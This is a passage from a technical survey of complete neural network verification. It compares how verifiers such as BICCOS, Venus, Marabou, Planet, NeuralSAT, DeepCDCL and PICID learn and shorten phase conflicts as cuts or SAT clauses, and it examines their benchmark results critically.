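In the example, all three leaves reach their best bounds with every multiplier at zero. A verifier that dropped every literal with a zero multiplier would return to the root each time and shorten nothing.

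A positive multiplier does not prove that a literal is necessary either, so BICCOS may keep unnecessary literals. The remaining literals might suffice with different multipliers, and a short optimisation can stop at a positive value where zero would work equally well.

The influence score reflects both effects of a split because it uses the bound itself, but it depends on the order of the splits. The two literals in "a active, b active" are equally necessary, yet the neuron that the search splits first scores 0 and the other scores 1.

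A score can be negative, in which case dropping the literal may raise the bound. An extra literal can never lower the bound in an exact relaxation, but it sometimes does in bound propagation, because the slopes and multipliers change as well. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification*, measured how often this happens in α,β-CROWN on five networks. The bound fell in 0.1 to 3.4 per cent of the steps from a subproblem to its child. On the worst network, 28 per cent of the paths through the search trees contained at least one such step.

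The scores and multipliers therefore only suggest which literals to try dropping. The cut is sound because BICCOS computes a new bound without them.

### Shallow subproblems first

One round keeps at least half of the literals, so the length of the original conflict limits how much the shortened cut can remove. A conflict with 16 literals still has at least eight after shortening, and its cut removes at most 1/40,320 of the relaxed cube's volume. A conflict with six literals can shrink to three, and its cut then removes 1/6 of the volume.

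BICCOS therefore searches breadth-first, starting with the subproblems that have the fewest literals. Without shared cuts, search order hardly matters when the property holds, because the verifier has to settle every branch. Zhou and colleagues note that depth-first search is slightly preferred in that case because it accesses memory efficiently.

In each iteration, BICCOS splits a batch of open subproblems and bounds the children using all the cuts found so far. It then tries to shorten the conflicts from the verified children and makes any new cuts available to every open subproblem. In the experiments, it shortened conflicts only during the first 40 iterations, though later iterations could still use the resulting cuts.

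In the example, even the right cut, z_b ≥ 1, comes too late to help. When BICCOS finds this cut, it has already split "a active", and the only other subproblem that may still be open is "a active, b active". The cut has no effect there because neuron b is already active.

### Several trees before the main search

A second tree that splits on b first finds the same cut immediately. Its child "b inactive" has a bound of 0.5, so the conflict has only one literal and needs no shortening. The verifier can then use z_b ≥ 1 in the first tree. As in the section on bound propagation, this cut raises the bound on "a active" to 0.5, which verifies that subproblem without a split on b.

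This saves no work in such a small example. The root, counted once, and the two children in each tree make five subproblems, as many as the first tree needed by itself. A second tree saves work when its cuts eliminate more subproblems than building it adds.

BICCOS's multi-tree search applies this idea before the main search. It tries several splits of the same subproblem in parallel, shares the resulting cuts among all the trees, and prioritizes the subproblems with the highest lower bounds. It then keeps the cuts, discards every tree except the one it has expanded most often, and continues with ordinary branching there. Zhou and colleagues take the frequent expansion as a sign that this tree's bounds are closest to proving the property.

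The published setting uses five rounds, each of which splits the best 50 subproblems into 400. Each subproblem therefore gets eight children, as if the verifier had tried four neurons on it. The five rounds create at most 2,000 subproblems in total. If each child fixes one more neuron, each conflict has at most five literals even before shortening.

### How many more instances BICCOS verifies

Zhou and colleagues compared BICCOS with β-CROWN and with GCP-CROWN using CPLEX's cuts, running all three on the same machine with the same rule for choosing neurons. The table gives the number of instances verified. The first seven rows are the networks, often called the SDP-FO models, on which Zhang and colleagues had tested solver cuts. Each of these rows covers 200 images. The last column counts the instances without a known counterexample.

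| Benchmark | β-CROWN | Solver cuts | BICCOS, base | Base and multi-tree search | BICCOS, automatic | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST CNN-A-Adv | 142 | 141 | 153 | 153 | 151 | 153 |
| CIFAR CNN-A-Adv | 91 | 97 | 95 | 95 | 98 | 100 |
| CIFAR CNN-A-Adv-4 | 93 | 96 | 96 | 95 | 97 | 99 |
| CIFAR CNN-A-Mix | 85 | 95 | 94 | 94 | 97 | 106 |
| CIFAR CNN-A-Mix-4 | 102 | 109 | 110 | 108 | 112 | 115 |
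| CIFAR CNN-B-Adv | 95 | 98 | 104 | 105 | 109 | 130 |
| CIFAR CNN-B-Adv-4 | 112 | 117 | 120 | 121 | 124 | 127 |
| oval21 (30 instances) | 20 | 25 | 22 | 21 | 26 | 27 |
| cifar100-2024 (200 instances) | 119 | 119 | 125 | 123 | 125 | 168 |
| tinyimagenet-2024 (200 instances) | 135 | 134 | 140 | 140 | 140 | 157 |

The base version uses learned cuts and shortening, but not solver cuts or multi-tree search. The automatic version can add either of these, depending on the size of the network and the number of properties.

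The base version verifies between 2 and 11 more instances than β-CROWN on every benchmark. On cifar100-2024 and tinyimagenet-2024, CPLEX produced no cuts, so the gains of six and five instances there come from a kind of cut that was previously unavailable. These gains are modest compared with what remains, since 43 cifar100-2024 instances without a known counterexample are still undecided.

The base version differs from β-CROWN in its search order as well as its cuts. Zhou and colleagues did not test breadth-first search without learned cuts, or learned cuts without shortening. The table therefore shows only the combined effect of search order, learned cuts and shortening. The only reason to expect shortening to be the essential part is the argument about cuts in the same tree.

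Solver cuts are still better on some small networks. With them, the verifier solves 25 of the 30 oval21 instances (83.3 per cent), compared with 22 (73.3 per cent) for the base version, and it also does slightly better on CIFAR CNN-A-Adv and CNN-A-Mix. The two kinds of cut complement each other, and the automatic version, which can use both, does better than solver cuts alone on every benchmark. On the MNIST network, however, it verifies two fewer images than the base version.

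Multi-tree search contributes little. Compared with the base version, it verifies one more instance on each of two benchmarks, the same number on four, and one or two fewer on each of the other four, for a net loss of four instances. Zhou and colleagues nevertheless write that it significantly improves performance, citing an increase to 54.5 per cent on CNN-B-Adv. That figure, 109 images, is the result for the automatic version. Multi-tree search without solver cuts verified 105, one more than the base version.

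### Averages over different instances

Zhou and colleagues also report how many subproblems each method visited on the instances it verified by branching. The cuts usually reduced this number, but the averages are difficult to interpret:

| Benchmark | β-CROWN | Solver cuts | BICCOS, base | Base and multi-tree search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR CNN-A-Adv | 63,810 | 28,559 | 18,614 | 20,134 |
| CIFAR CNN-A-Mix-4 | 1,566 | 18,271 | 26,609 | 8,254 |
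| CIFAR CNN-B-Adv | 18,106 | 17,310 | 9,804 | 9,013 |
| oval21 | 36,299 | 13,182 | 10,589 | 7,378 |
| cifar100-2024 | 1,886 | 1,884 | 1,465 | 892 |
| tinyimagenet-2024 | 907 | 809 | 903 | 897 |

On CNN-A-Mix-4, the base version visited on average seventeen times as many subproblems as β-CROWN. Zhou and colleagues suggest that cuts may help less on such a complex model. But the base version also verified eight more images, and β-CROWN's average excludes images on which it timed out.

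By a rough calculation, eight extra images could account for BICCOS's higher average. Suppose β-CROWN verified 20 images by branching, and BICCOS built equally large trees for those 20 and then verified eight more. BICCOS's average would reach 26,609 subproblems if each of the eight took about 89,000. The average times are compatible with this explanation. Multiplied by the number of verified images, they come to about 767 seconds for BICCOS and 82 for β-CROWN. If the extra images account for the whole difference, each took about 86 seconds, well within the 200-second limit.

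Multi-tree search verified two fewer images on this network than the base version, and the average dropped by more than two thirds. This too suggests that a few hard images dominate the average. A real increase in the number of subproblems is still possible, and only a comparison on the images that both methods verified could settle the question.

A lower average number of subproblems is better evidence when the method also verifies more instances, because the extra instances are usually harder. On CIFAR CNN-A-Adv, the base version needed fewer than a third as many subproblems as β-CROWN while verifying four more images. The reductions on CNN-B-Adv and oval21 are convincing for the same reason.

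On tinyimagenet-2024, BICCOS averaged 13.85 seconds and β-CROWN averaged 28.88. Their average numbers of subproblems were almost the same, so fewer subproblems cannot explain the difference in time.

Another inconsistency is that the paper's main comparison combines results from two configurations of BICCOS in a single row. The times in that row match the base version on cifar100-2024 and tinyimagenet-2024 but the automatic version on oval21.

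Learned cuts can have a noticeable effect even though they are few compared with those from a solver. The base version generated an average of 91 to 169 per hard instance, whereas CPLEX supplied about 5,600 on oval21.

### Dependencies between pairs of neurons

A verifier can also find short conflicts without first verifying a subproblem. Venus does this by looking for pairs of neurons where fixing one in a particular phase determines the other's phase (Botoeva, Kouvaros and colleagues, 2020, *Efficient Verification of ReLU-Based Neural Networks via Dependency Analysis*). With n unstable neurons, each such dependency rules out a quarter of the 2ⁿ phase assignments.

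For neurons in consecutive layers, Venus subtracts the earlier neuron's contribution from the bounds on the later neuron's input. Suppose a neuron c has input y₁ − y₂, where y₁ lies between 0 and 2 and y₂ between 0 and 1. Its input ranges from −1 to 2, so c is unstable. If neuron 2 is inactive, y₂ is 0 and the input to c cannot be negative. Neurons 2 and c therefore cannot both be inactive, which gives the cut z₂ + z_c ≥ 1. Venus runs this test only with the earlier neuron inactive, because inactivity fixes that neuron's output at 0, whereas an active neuron can have any output from 0 to its upper bound.

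For two neurons in the same layer, Venus sets one neuron's input to zero and bounds the other's. In the earlier example, the inputs are x₁ − 0.5 and −x₁ − 0.5, so when either is zero, the other is −1. The possible pairs of inputs form a convex set that crosses each axis only on its negative side. The set therefore cannot reach the region where both inputs are positive, which means the neurons are never both active.

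The test finds no dependency between neurons a and b in the running example, because b can still range from −2 to 2 when a is zero, and all four combinations of phases occur. BICCOS finds z_b ≥ 1 because it uses the property as well as the network. A dependency cut, however, remains valid when the property changes.

Few dependencies hold at the root, where most neurons are still free, so Venus searches for them while the MILP solver is branching. A dependency found inside a subproblem may rely on the phases already fixed there, and its cut includes those literals too. For example, suppose neuron 3 is active and neuron 5 inactive in the current subproblem, and Venus finds that neurons 2 and c cannot both be inactive there. The cut is

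(1 − z₃) + z₅ + z₂ + z_c ≥ 1.

Outside that subproblem, at least one of the first two terms is 1 in every integer solution, so the cut has no effect. Inside it, the cut reduces to z₂ + z_c ≥ 1. Unlike an unshortened cut from a verified subproblem, this cut can help immediately, because the subproblem is still open and the cut applies to all its descendants.

The time needed to search for dependencies grows with the square of the layer width. Venus was fastest when it ran this search at only about one in every 4,000 to 7,000 opportunities the solver gave it to add cuts.

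Botoeva and colleagues tested dependency cuts on 100 images, using a network with two hidden layers of 512 neurons each. The verifier solved 98 images with the ordinary MILP formulation and 98 with dependency cuts, but the cuts reduced its average time from 38.2 to 25.8 seconds. With the single-neuron cuts of Anderson and colleagues, it solved all 100 images, but the average fell only to 36.0 seconds. These averages include only images that every configuration solved, so they avoid the difficulty with the BICCOS figures.

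A later version, Venus2, also uses dependencies to choose which neurons to split. *Towards Scalable Complete Verification of Relu Neural Networks via Dependency-based Branching* (2021) describes how this splitting divides the problem into smaller MILPs with fewer integer variables. Zhou and colleagues compared Venus2 with a MILP solver that used BICCOS's cuts. They avoided GPU bound propagation in the final solving step so that it would not hide differences in cut strength. The solver with BICCOS's cuts was faster on all four benchmarks, even though it solved a single MILP without Venus2's additional splitting.

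The comparison is suggestive but does not isolate the effect of the cuts. BICCOS first had to run its own branch-and-bound search to find the cuts, and Zhou and colleagues did not include the same MILP without learned cuts as a baseline. That baseline matters because Zhang and colleagues had already found that Gurobi with good neuron bounds could outperform specialised verifiers on oval21.

### Lemmas from simulated splits

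A verifier can also learn about phases while deciding which neuron to split. *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification* (Davis, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) simulates several candidate splits. It computes bounds in both children of each candidate, splits those children again, and chooses the neuron that seems to make the most progress.

The simulated splits also give new bounds on the other neurons. Every network input in the parent belongs to one of its children, so the smallest of the children's lower bounds on a neuron's input is valid for the parent, and so is the largest of their upper bounds. If the new bounds allow only one phase, the neuron becomes stable.

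Suppose the running example has another neuron c with input y_a + y_b − 2.5. Bound propagation at the root gives an upper bound of 0.5, so c is unstable. Splitting a alone does not fix this, because the upper bound is still 0.5 when a is active. When the simulation splits b as well, the upper bound is at most −0.5 in all four cases. Neuron c is therefore always inactive, and z_c ≤ 0 is a valid cut with only one literal. A cut found this way deeper in the tree may hold only in the current subproblem.

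Davis and colleagues used these facts in the CPU-based verifier Marabou. They simulated two levels of splits for ten candidate neurons at each of the top five levels of the tree. With an established rule for choosing further splits, the verifier solved 47 instances on one benchmark, up from 30. But it also solved 47 without fixing any phases in this way, so the whole gain came from better branching. On a second benchmark, phase fixing reduced the average time from 147.6 to 114.9 seconds but did not increase the number of instances solved.

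They did not use these phase lemmas in α,β-CROWN because its bounds can become looser after a split, and they describe phase fixing as unsound there. This reasoning is mistaken because a looser bound can still be sound. If the bounds in both children are valid, combining them gives a valid bound for the parent. If that bound is looser than the old one, the verifier can keep the old one.

Davis and Wu (2026), in *Learning Lookahead Lemmas for Neural Network Verification*, prove that the combined bounds are sound and use them in α,β-CROWN. Their method fixes each unstable neuron in both phases before the search starts and runs one inexpensive bound computation for each phase. It records two kinds of lemma:

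- If the computation shows that the phase contains no counterexample, the opposite phase must hold.
- If fixing the phase leaves another neuron with only one possible phase, the first phase implies the second.

These lemmas correspond to conflicts with one and two literals. In the example with a and b, four computations are enough to show that neither "a inactive" nor "b inactive" contains a counterexample, which gives the cuts z_a ≥ 1 and z_b ≥ 1. Together, these cuts prove the property at the root.

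Davis and Wu also use the implications to shorten conflicts that BICCOS finds. If a conflict contains p, q and r, and p implies r, the verifier can drop r. If implications from two of the literals contradict each other, those two already form a conflict, and the verifier can drop the rest.

When the implications are not enough, the method builds the conflict from an empty set, adding one literal at a time and computing new bounds after each addition. It starts with the literals that tightened the bounds most in the initial tests and stops as soon as the literals added so far form a conflict. For "a active, b inactive", it can start with "b inactive", which raised the bound on f by 1 at the root, and stop after that one literal. This ordering does not depend on where the search split each neuron. But the method may need a bound computation for every literal, while one round of BICCOS needs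 only one computation in total.

A conflict can survive this process unchanged without being minimal for the bounding method, contrary to Davis and Wu's description, because the process tests only one order of the literals. Suppose q and r form a conflict but the order is p, q, r. Neither p alone nor p and q together form a conflict, so the process returns all three literals, although p is unnecessary.

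In α,β-CROWN, the method shortened 16 to 47 per cent of the conflicts it tried, depending on the benchmark. The complete system also tightened neuron bounds and used the implications to discard subproblems. It verified nine more instances than BICCOS alone over four benchmarks, but Davis and Wu did not measure how many of these came from shorter cuts. The largest reduction in subproblems was on CNN-B-Adv, where the average fell from 9,096 to 2,652, but the average time fell only from 17.9 to 16.1 seconds.

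The improvement was larger in Marabou, which derives its learned conflicts from proofs. The number of properties it proved rose from 99 to 124 on aircraft collision-avoidance networks, from 102 to 137 on handwritten-digit networks and from 242 to 266 on language networks. However, it found 21 fewer counterexamples on the language networks, which Davis and Wu attribute to the changed search order.

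The BICCOS baseline in these experiments was much weaker than in the original paper. On all four benchmarks, the number of counterexamples Davis and Wu found matches the upper limit of Zhou and colleagues, so the two studies appear to use the same instances.

| Benchmark | BICCOS base, 2024 | BICCOS automatic, 2024 | BICCOS baseline, 2026 | With lookahead lemmas, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR CNN-A-Adv | 95 | 98 | 91 | 92 |
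| CIFAR CNN-A-Mix | 94 | 97 | 88 | 90 |
| CIFAR CNN-B-Adv | 104 | 109 | 95 | 97 |
| TinyImageNet | 140 | 140 | 131 | 135 |

Even with the lemmas, the 2026 system verified fewer instances than BICCOS had in 2024. Davis and Wu used an older GPU, an A100 instead of an H100, but allowed 350 seconds per instance on CNN-B-Adv, compared with 200 in the earlier experiments. They do not say whether they turned on solver cuts, and the 2024 base version did better without them. The lemmas improved their baseline, but it is unclear whether they would add as much to BICCOS at its 2024 performance.

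## Conflicts as clauses in a SAT solver

A cut adds a conflict to the relaxation, where it can change a bound. A verifier can also pass the conflict to a satisfiability (SAT) solver, a program that looks for true-or-false values that satisfy a list of logical conditions. The SAT solver then tracks which phases to fix, and the verifier examines the resulting subproblems. Verifiers worked this way several years before BICCOS turned conflicts into cuts.

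### Clauses, forced phases and backjumps

The SAT solver has one Boolean variable for each unstable neuron, which is true if the neuron is active. A clause is a list of literals, at least one of which must hold. Reversing each phase in a conflict gives a clause. For example, if "a active, b inactive" is a conflict, the clause is "a inactive or b active", which every counterexample must satisfy.

Modern SAT solvers also derive new clauses from their own failures, a technique called conflict-driven clause learning (CDCL). Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer (2023), in *A DPLL(T) Framework for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, illustrate it with an example that amounts to five neurons and four known conflicts:

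| Conflict | Clause |
|---|---|
| 1 active, 2 inactive | 1 inactive or 2 active |
| 1 active, 3 inactive, 5 inactive | 1 inactive or 3 active or 5 active |
| 2 active, 4 inactive | 2 inactive or 4 active |
| 3 active, 4 active | 3 inactive or 4 inactive |

The solver guesses phases one at a time and numbers its guesses, which are called decisions. Suppose decision 3 makes neuron 5 inactive, decisions 4 and 5 fix neurons outside the table, and decision 6 makes neuron 1 active. The solver then applies unit propagation, the rule that when all but one of a clause's literals are false, the remaining one must be true. Because neuron 1 is active, neuron 2 must be active, and therefore so must neuron 4. Because neuron 5 is inactive, neuron 3 must be active. But neurons 3 and 4 cannot both be active, so the solver has reached a contradiction.

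The solver then traces the contradiction back to its causes. Neuron 3 was active because 1 was active and 5 inactive. Neuron 4 was active because of 2, and 2 because of 1. Therefore "1 active, 5 inactive" is already a conflict, and the solver adds the clause "1 inactive or 5 active". Each step back is a resolution, which joins two clauses that contain the same neuron in opposite phases into one clause without that neuron.

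The new conflict depends only on decisions 3 and 6, so the solver cancels decisions 4, 5 and 6 together (backjumping). The new clause then immediately forces neuron 1 to be inactive, whatever the solver next decides about the other neurons. Ordinary branch-and-bound would reverse only decision 6, and might reach the same contradiction again under every other combination of phases for decisions 4 and 5.

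The solver also restarts occasionally. It cancels all its decisions but keeps the clauses, and usually makes its next decisions in a different order.

### What the verifier contributes

In NeuralSAT, the verifier that Duong and colleagues built, the SAT solver starts with clauses that only require each neuron to be active or inactive. It gets all its information about the network's weights from the theory solver, the component that handles the arithmetic. After each round of decisions and forced phases, the theory solver checks whether the fixed phases still allow a counterexample. If they do not, it reports a conflict. If they might, it looks for other neurons whose phases now follow from the tighter bounds and passes those phases to the SAT solver. NeuralSAT has proved the property when a contradiction remains and there is no decision left to cancel.

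Duong and colleagues show this on a network with two hidden neurons, whose inputs are p = 1 − x₁/2 + x₂/2 and q = x₁ + x₂ − 1, with x₁ between −1 and 1 and x₂ between −2 and 2. The property to verify is that the output, ReLU(q) − ReLU(p) − 1, is never positive. If q is inactive, the output is at most −1, so the solver learns the clause "q active". If q is active, x₁ + x₂ is at least 1, which makes p at least 0.5, so p is active too. The output is then 1.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ − 3, which is at most −0.5, so the literals "p active" and "q active" form a conflict. But p was active only because q was, so "q active" is a conflict by itself. This contradicts the first learned clause, so the property holds.

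Tracing a forced phase back to its cause shortened this conflict from two literals to one. The same step doesn't help if every conflict the verifier returns contains all the decisions on the path. Suppose the solver has decided d₁, d₂ and d₃, and the verifier returns all three as a conflict. The resulting clause reverses d₃. If the verifier then refutes d₁, d₂ and the reverse of d₃, resolution gives the conflict "d₁, d₂", which reverses d₂. A depth-first search without learning takes the same steps. Until the solver restarts, it can improve on that search only if it gets conflicts that omit some of the decisions.

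### Shortening conflicts with slack variables

Ehlers (2017), in *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks*, already shortened conflicts in this way. His verifier, Planet, combines a modified version of the SAT solver MiniSat with a linear programming solver. Before each decision, it checks whether the triangle relaxation has a solution with the fixed phases and the undesired output. If not, Planet looks for a small part of the path that is enough to rule out a solution.

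Planet finds the conflict with elastic filtering. It gives each fixed neuron a slack variable, which allows the neuron's phase constraints to be violated. Planet then minimises a weighted sum of the slacks, finds the neuron with the largest slack and makes that neuron's constraints strict again. It repeats this until the program has no solution. The neurons whose constraints it made strict form the conflict.

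In the leaf "a active, b inactive" of the running example, a counterexample needs f < 0, so the two outputs must add up to more than 2.5. Since y_a can reach 2 without any slack, the solution with the least slack raises y_b to about 0.5 and uses slack only on b. Planet therefore makes b's constraints strict first. This forces y_b = 0, and y_a is at most 2, so the program has no solution and "b inactive" is a conflict by itself. BICCOS found the same one-literal conflict by dropping literals and testing what was left. Elastic filtering instead builds the conflict up, solving about one linear program per literal. The resulting conflict can still contain a literal that later additions have made unnecessary.

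Planet also learns clauses from subproblems it cannot refute. It minimises the sum of the outputs of the neurons that are still free. If the minimum is positive, these neurons cannot all be inactive. At the root of the running example, the outputs must add up to more than 2.5, which gives the clause "a active or b active".

Ehlers compared Planet with the general solvers Yices and Gurobi on 500 problems about predicting vehicle collisions. Both general solvers were too slow to be practical until he gave them Planet's linear relaxation as extra constraints. With these constraints, Gurobi was slightly faster than Planet on most problems, so the relaxation accounts for much of Planet's advantage. On a digit classifier with 1,341 nodes, Planet took 107 seconds to prove that changing the pixels of one image of a 3 by up to 8 per cent could not make the network classify it as a 4. With changes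 of up to 12 per cent, Planet ran out of time after four hours, and Ehlers reports that it learned long conflict clauses during that run.

Liu, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *DeepCDCL*, kept elastic filtering but found that it was often slow, so their verifier runs it in separate threads while the search continues. Ten threads search, using Z3 as the SAT solver and the verifier Marabou for the subproblems, and ten others shorten conflicts. A shared pool makes each clause available to every search thread. The shortening threads process only the latest refuted path. They first check that the linear program can refute the full path, then look for a smaller conflict by binary search.

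In one example, on a digit classifier with two layers of 256 neurons, Marabou explored 179 states and DeepCDCL explored only 17. DeepCDCL first found the conflict "a active" and then "a inactive, b active", so both neurons had to be inactive. With b inactive, Marabou could show that a third neuron, c, was never active. The last conflict, "a inactive, c inactive", completed the proof.

Liu and colleagues tested DeepCDCL on ACAS Xu, a set of 45 small networks for aircraft collision avoidance, with 1,800 seconds per task. It proved 47 more properties than Marabou and found two more counterexamples. On 470 tasks with digit classifiers, it proved four more properties than Marabou but found six fewer counterexamples. They attribute the missing counterexamples to the search order, because once DeepCDCL enters a part of the tree without counterexamples, it stays there until it has proved that there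 are none. DeepCDCL also limits how often it splits the input region and uses leaner data structures than Marabou. They did not test these changes separately, so the clauses may not account for all the gains.

### Restarts as new search trees

A plain clause, like a plain cut, can help only in a search tree other than the one that produced it, such as the new tree built after a restart.

NeuralSAT relies on this more than on shortening. It finds conflicts with linear programming and the bound propagation library that α,β-CROWN also uses. It removes forced phases from a conflict as described above, but does not filter out unnecessary decisions. It restarts after 300 subproblems or 50 seconds, at most three times, and avoids repeating an earlier order of decisions.

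Duong and colleagues measured the effect of restarts on 60 hard robustness problems. They had excluded any problem that α,β-CROWN and MN-BaB could solve within 20 seconds. NeuralSAT proved 58 of the 60 with restarts and 38 without them. Restarts also reduced the median number of decisions by 9 per cent and the median number of iterations by 11 per cent.

It is unclear how much of this gain comes from the clauses. A restart also changes the order of the splits, which can make a hard problem easy even if the verifier keeps no clauses. Duong and colleagues argue that restarts would help little without learned clauses, but they did not test this.

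The length of the clauses is another reason for doubt. On the largest network in the study, which has 62,464 neurons, clauses had 16 literals on average. A clause of that length rules out only one in 65,536 combinations of phases, though Duong and colleagues point out that this amounts to 2^62,448 combinations. It can force the phase of one neuron only after the new search has fixed the other 15 in the phases that the clause excludes.

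Across all five benchmarks, NeuralSAT proved 411 properties, compared with 452 for α,β-CROWN and 367 for MN-BaB. It also found the most counterexamples, 136. An early prototype with clause learning was therefore already competitive, though α,β-CROWN solved all 60 of the hard problems without clause learning.

### Reading a conflict off a proof

Elastic filtering has to solve new linear programs for each conflict. *PICID* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) avoids most of this work by using the proof that the verifier has already found. It connects Marabou to the SAT solver CaDiCaL through a standard interface.

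When Marabou shows that a subproblem contains no counterexample, it can supply a Farkas certificate. This is a list of coefficients that combine the subproblem's linear equations into one equation that cannot hold within its variable bounds. The coefficients play the same role as the multipliers that bound propagation uses to prove a subproblem empty.

The paper's toy network shows how this works. It has three inputs between 0 and 1 and two hidden neurons:

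- v₁ = x₁ − x₂, with y₁ = ReLU(v₁)
- v₂ = 2x₂ + x₃, with y₂ = ReLU(v₂)
- output o = y₂ − y₁

The undesired output is o ≤ −2. For each neuron, Marabou adds a variable sⱼ = yⱼ − vⱼ, which is never negative and is zero when the neuron is active. Fixing neuron 1 as active therefore adds the bound s₁ ≤ 0, and fixing it as inactive adds y₁ ≤ 0.

Suppose neuron 1 is active. Adding and subtracting the network's equations eliminates v₁, v₂, y₁ and y₂, and leaves

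x₁ − 3x₂ − x₃ + s₁ − s₂ + o = 0.

But x₁ is at most 1, s₁ is at most 0 and o is at most −2, while the subtracted variables are never negative. The left-hand side is therefore at most 1 − 2 = −1, so it cannot equal 0. Only the bound s₁ ≤ 0 came from a decision, so the conflict is "1 active" and its clause is "1 inactive".

Suppose instead that neuron 1 is inactive. The equation for the output gives y₁ − y₂ + o = 0, but the left-hand side is at most −2. The conflict is "1 inactive", so the clause is "1 active". Resolving the two clauses leaves a clause with no literals, which no assignment can satisfy, so the undesired output is impossible.

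At the root, Marabou also derives the bound s₂ ≤ 0, because v₂ is never negative and neuron 2 is therefore always active. A derived bound like this is called a bound lemma, and neither proof needs this one. The proof for "1 active" uses only s₂ ≥ 0, so PICID leaves the lemma out.

In a larger network, a proof usually does depend on lemmas, and the lemmas may depend on decisions. PICID therefore works backwards from the certificate:

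1. It lists every variable bound that has a nonzero coefficient in the combined equation.
2. If a bound came from a decision, it adds that decision to the conflict.
3. If a bound came from a lemma, it sets the lemma aside, and then tries to reduce the set of lemmas that the proof needs.
4. It repeats the analysis on the proof of each remaining lemma, using only bounds that Marabou had derived earlier.

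The analysis ends when every bound comes from a decision or from the original problem. PICID stores the result for each lemma to avoid analysing it twice. It uses the same procedure to give CaDiCaL the earlier phases that imply a forced phase.

Each of the toy network's leaves contains only one decision, so there is nothing to shorten. If the search had fixed ten neurons elsewhere in a larger network before neuron 1, the same certificates would still work, and the clauses would have one literal.

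In BICCOS, a literal can matter even when its multiplier is zero. PICID's encoding avoids this problem because the exact line that replaces a split neuron's triangle is itself a bound, such as s₁ ≤ 0, with its own coefficient in the certificate. If the proof uses none of the bounds that follow from a decision, it remains valid without that decision. Unlike BICCOS, PICID therefore does not need to retest the shorter conflict.

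The conflict still depends on which proof Marabou finds. In the running example's leaf "a active, b inactive", one proof combines y_b ≤ 0 with the bound y_a ≤ 2, which holds everywhere, and gives the conflict "b inactive". Another proof derives y_a ≤ 2 from y_a = a and a ≤ 2. The equation y_a = a depends on the decision "a active", so this conflict has both literals.

### A proof that another program can check

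PICID writes each proof in Alethe, a standard format for solvers that combine logic with arithmetic. Each Farkas certificate becomes a step that lists the constraints and their coefficients. The resolution steps that CaDiCaL records join these steps into a complete proof. An independent program, Carcara, then repeats every step in exact arithmetic. The proof does not cover Marabou's preprocessing, so Carcara would not catch an error there.

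Isac and colleagues compared PICID with a version of Marabou that writes Alethe proofs but does not learn clauses. They used four benchmarks with networks of 64 to 1,024 neurons. The time limit was 90 minutes per query for ACAS Xu and MNIST_FC, and 30 minutes for the other two.

| Benchmark (queries) | Marabou: proved | PICID: proved | PICID, 16 cores: proved | Marabou: counterexamples | PICID: counterexamples | PICID, 16 cores: counterexamples |
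|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu (180) | 82 | 95 | 110 | 40 | 42 | 45 |
| CERSYVE (20) | 7 | 8 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| SAFENLP (1,080) | 202 | 246 | 263 | 578 | 620 | 632 |
| MNIST_FC (540) | 165 | 209 | 215 | 36 | 25 | 54 |

PICID without parallel search was 2.3 to 5 times as fast as this version of Marabou on the properties that every method proved. It found fewer counterexamples on MNIST_FC, a weakness that DeepCDCL also had on digit classifiers. The experiments do not show how much the short conflicts contributed, because PICID also chooses its splits differently, partly with a rule from SAT solving, and Isac and colleagues did not test it with unshortened clauses.

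Without parallel search, PICID produced 504 proofs, and Carcara accepted 500 of them, or 99.2 per cent. Marabou settled another 54 properties during preprocessing, and PICID writes no proofs for those. With 16 cores, Carcara accepted 527 of the 532 proofs it finished checking, and ran out of time or memory on 12 more. The parallel proofs take longer to check, probably because each worker learns its own clauses and may prove the same facts as the others.

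Nearly all the failures were on CERSYVE, where rounding errors affect both verifiers. Carcara rejected two proofs of properties that only PICID had reported as proved. In other cases, Marabou detected that a certificate was invalid and marked a gap in the proof, called a hole. PICID's one wrong answer was to report that a property held although Marabou had found a counterexample. The proof contained holes marking the subproblems where the error could have occurred, so a user who accepts only complete, checked proofs would not have been misled.

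This reliability makes PICID slower than NeuralSAT, partly because PICID leaves out bound propagation through the whole network, which is hard to express as a detailed proof. On ACAS Xu, NeuralSAT proved 135 properties, 40 more than PICID without parallel search. The newer version of NeuralSAT also writes proofs, but its checker has to call a MILP solver repeatedly and uses floating-point arithmetic. That checker confirmed 58 of NeuralSAT's proofs, while Carcara confirmed 94 of PICID's.

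### The same conflict as a clause and as a cut

In the running example, "a active, b active" is a conflict. The corresponding clause requires a or b to be inactive, and the cut is z_a + z_b ≤ 1. Once the search fixes a as active, both force b to be inactive.

The cut and the clause have different effects while both neurons are free. At the root, the cut is enough to prove the property, as shown earlier, but the clause does nothing because unit propagation requires all but one of its literals to be contradicted. A clause with ten literals therefore has no effect until the search has contradicted nine of them. A cut with ten literals can in principle tighten the bound earlier, but such long cuts rarely do, for the reasons given in the section on verified subproblems.

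Once a clause has a single literal left, it can be stronger than the corresponding cut because it fixes the phase of that literal's neuron. The verifier can then treat the neuron as split, and in bound propagation a split can give a tighter bound than a cut on the same phase.

The SAT solver can also combine clauses in a way that the relaxation cannot. Written as cuts, the four conflicts in the table at the start of this section are

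- z₁ − z₂ ≤ 0
- z₁ − z₃ − z₅ ≤ 0
- z₂ − z₄ ≤ 0
- z₃ + z₄ ≤ 1

Their sum is 2z₁ − z₅ ≤ 1. When neuron 5 is inactive, this limits z₁ to 1/2, and the relaxation can reach that value by setting z₁, z₂, z₃ and z₄ all to 1/2. The solver's learned clause, "1 inactive or 5 active", corresponds to the cut z₁ − z₅ ≤ 0, which forces z₁ to 0 in the same case. To derive this cut from the sum, a verifier has to add −z₅ ≤ 0, divide by 2 and round the right-hand side down from 1/2 to 0. Resolution therefore has the same effect as a rounding cut, and the SAT solver finds useful combinations by analyzing the conflicts it reaches. BICCOS rounds only when two cuts differ in the phase of one neuron.

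Clauses are less suited to a GPU than cuts are. Thousands of subproblems can share one list of cuts and one backward pass, whereas a SAT solver follows one path at a time. Liu and colleagues describe poor support for parallel search as a weakness of the standard SAT design.

### Whether clauses need strengthening

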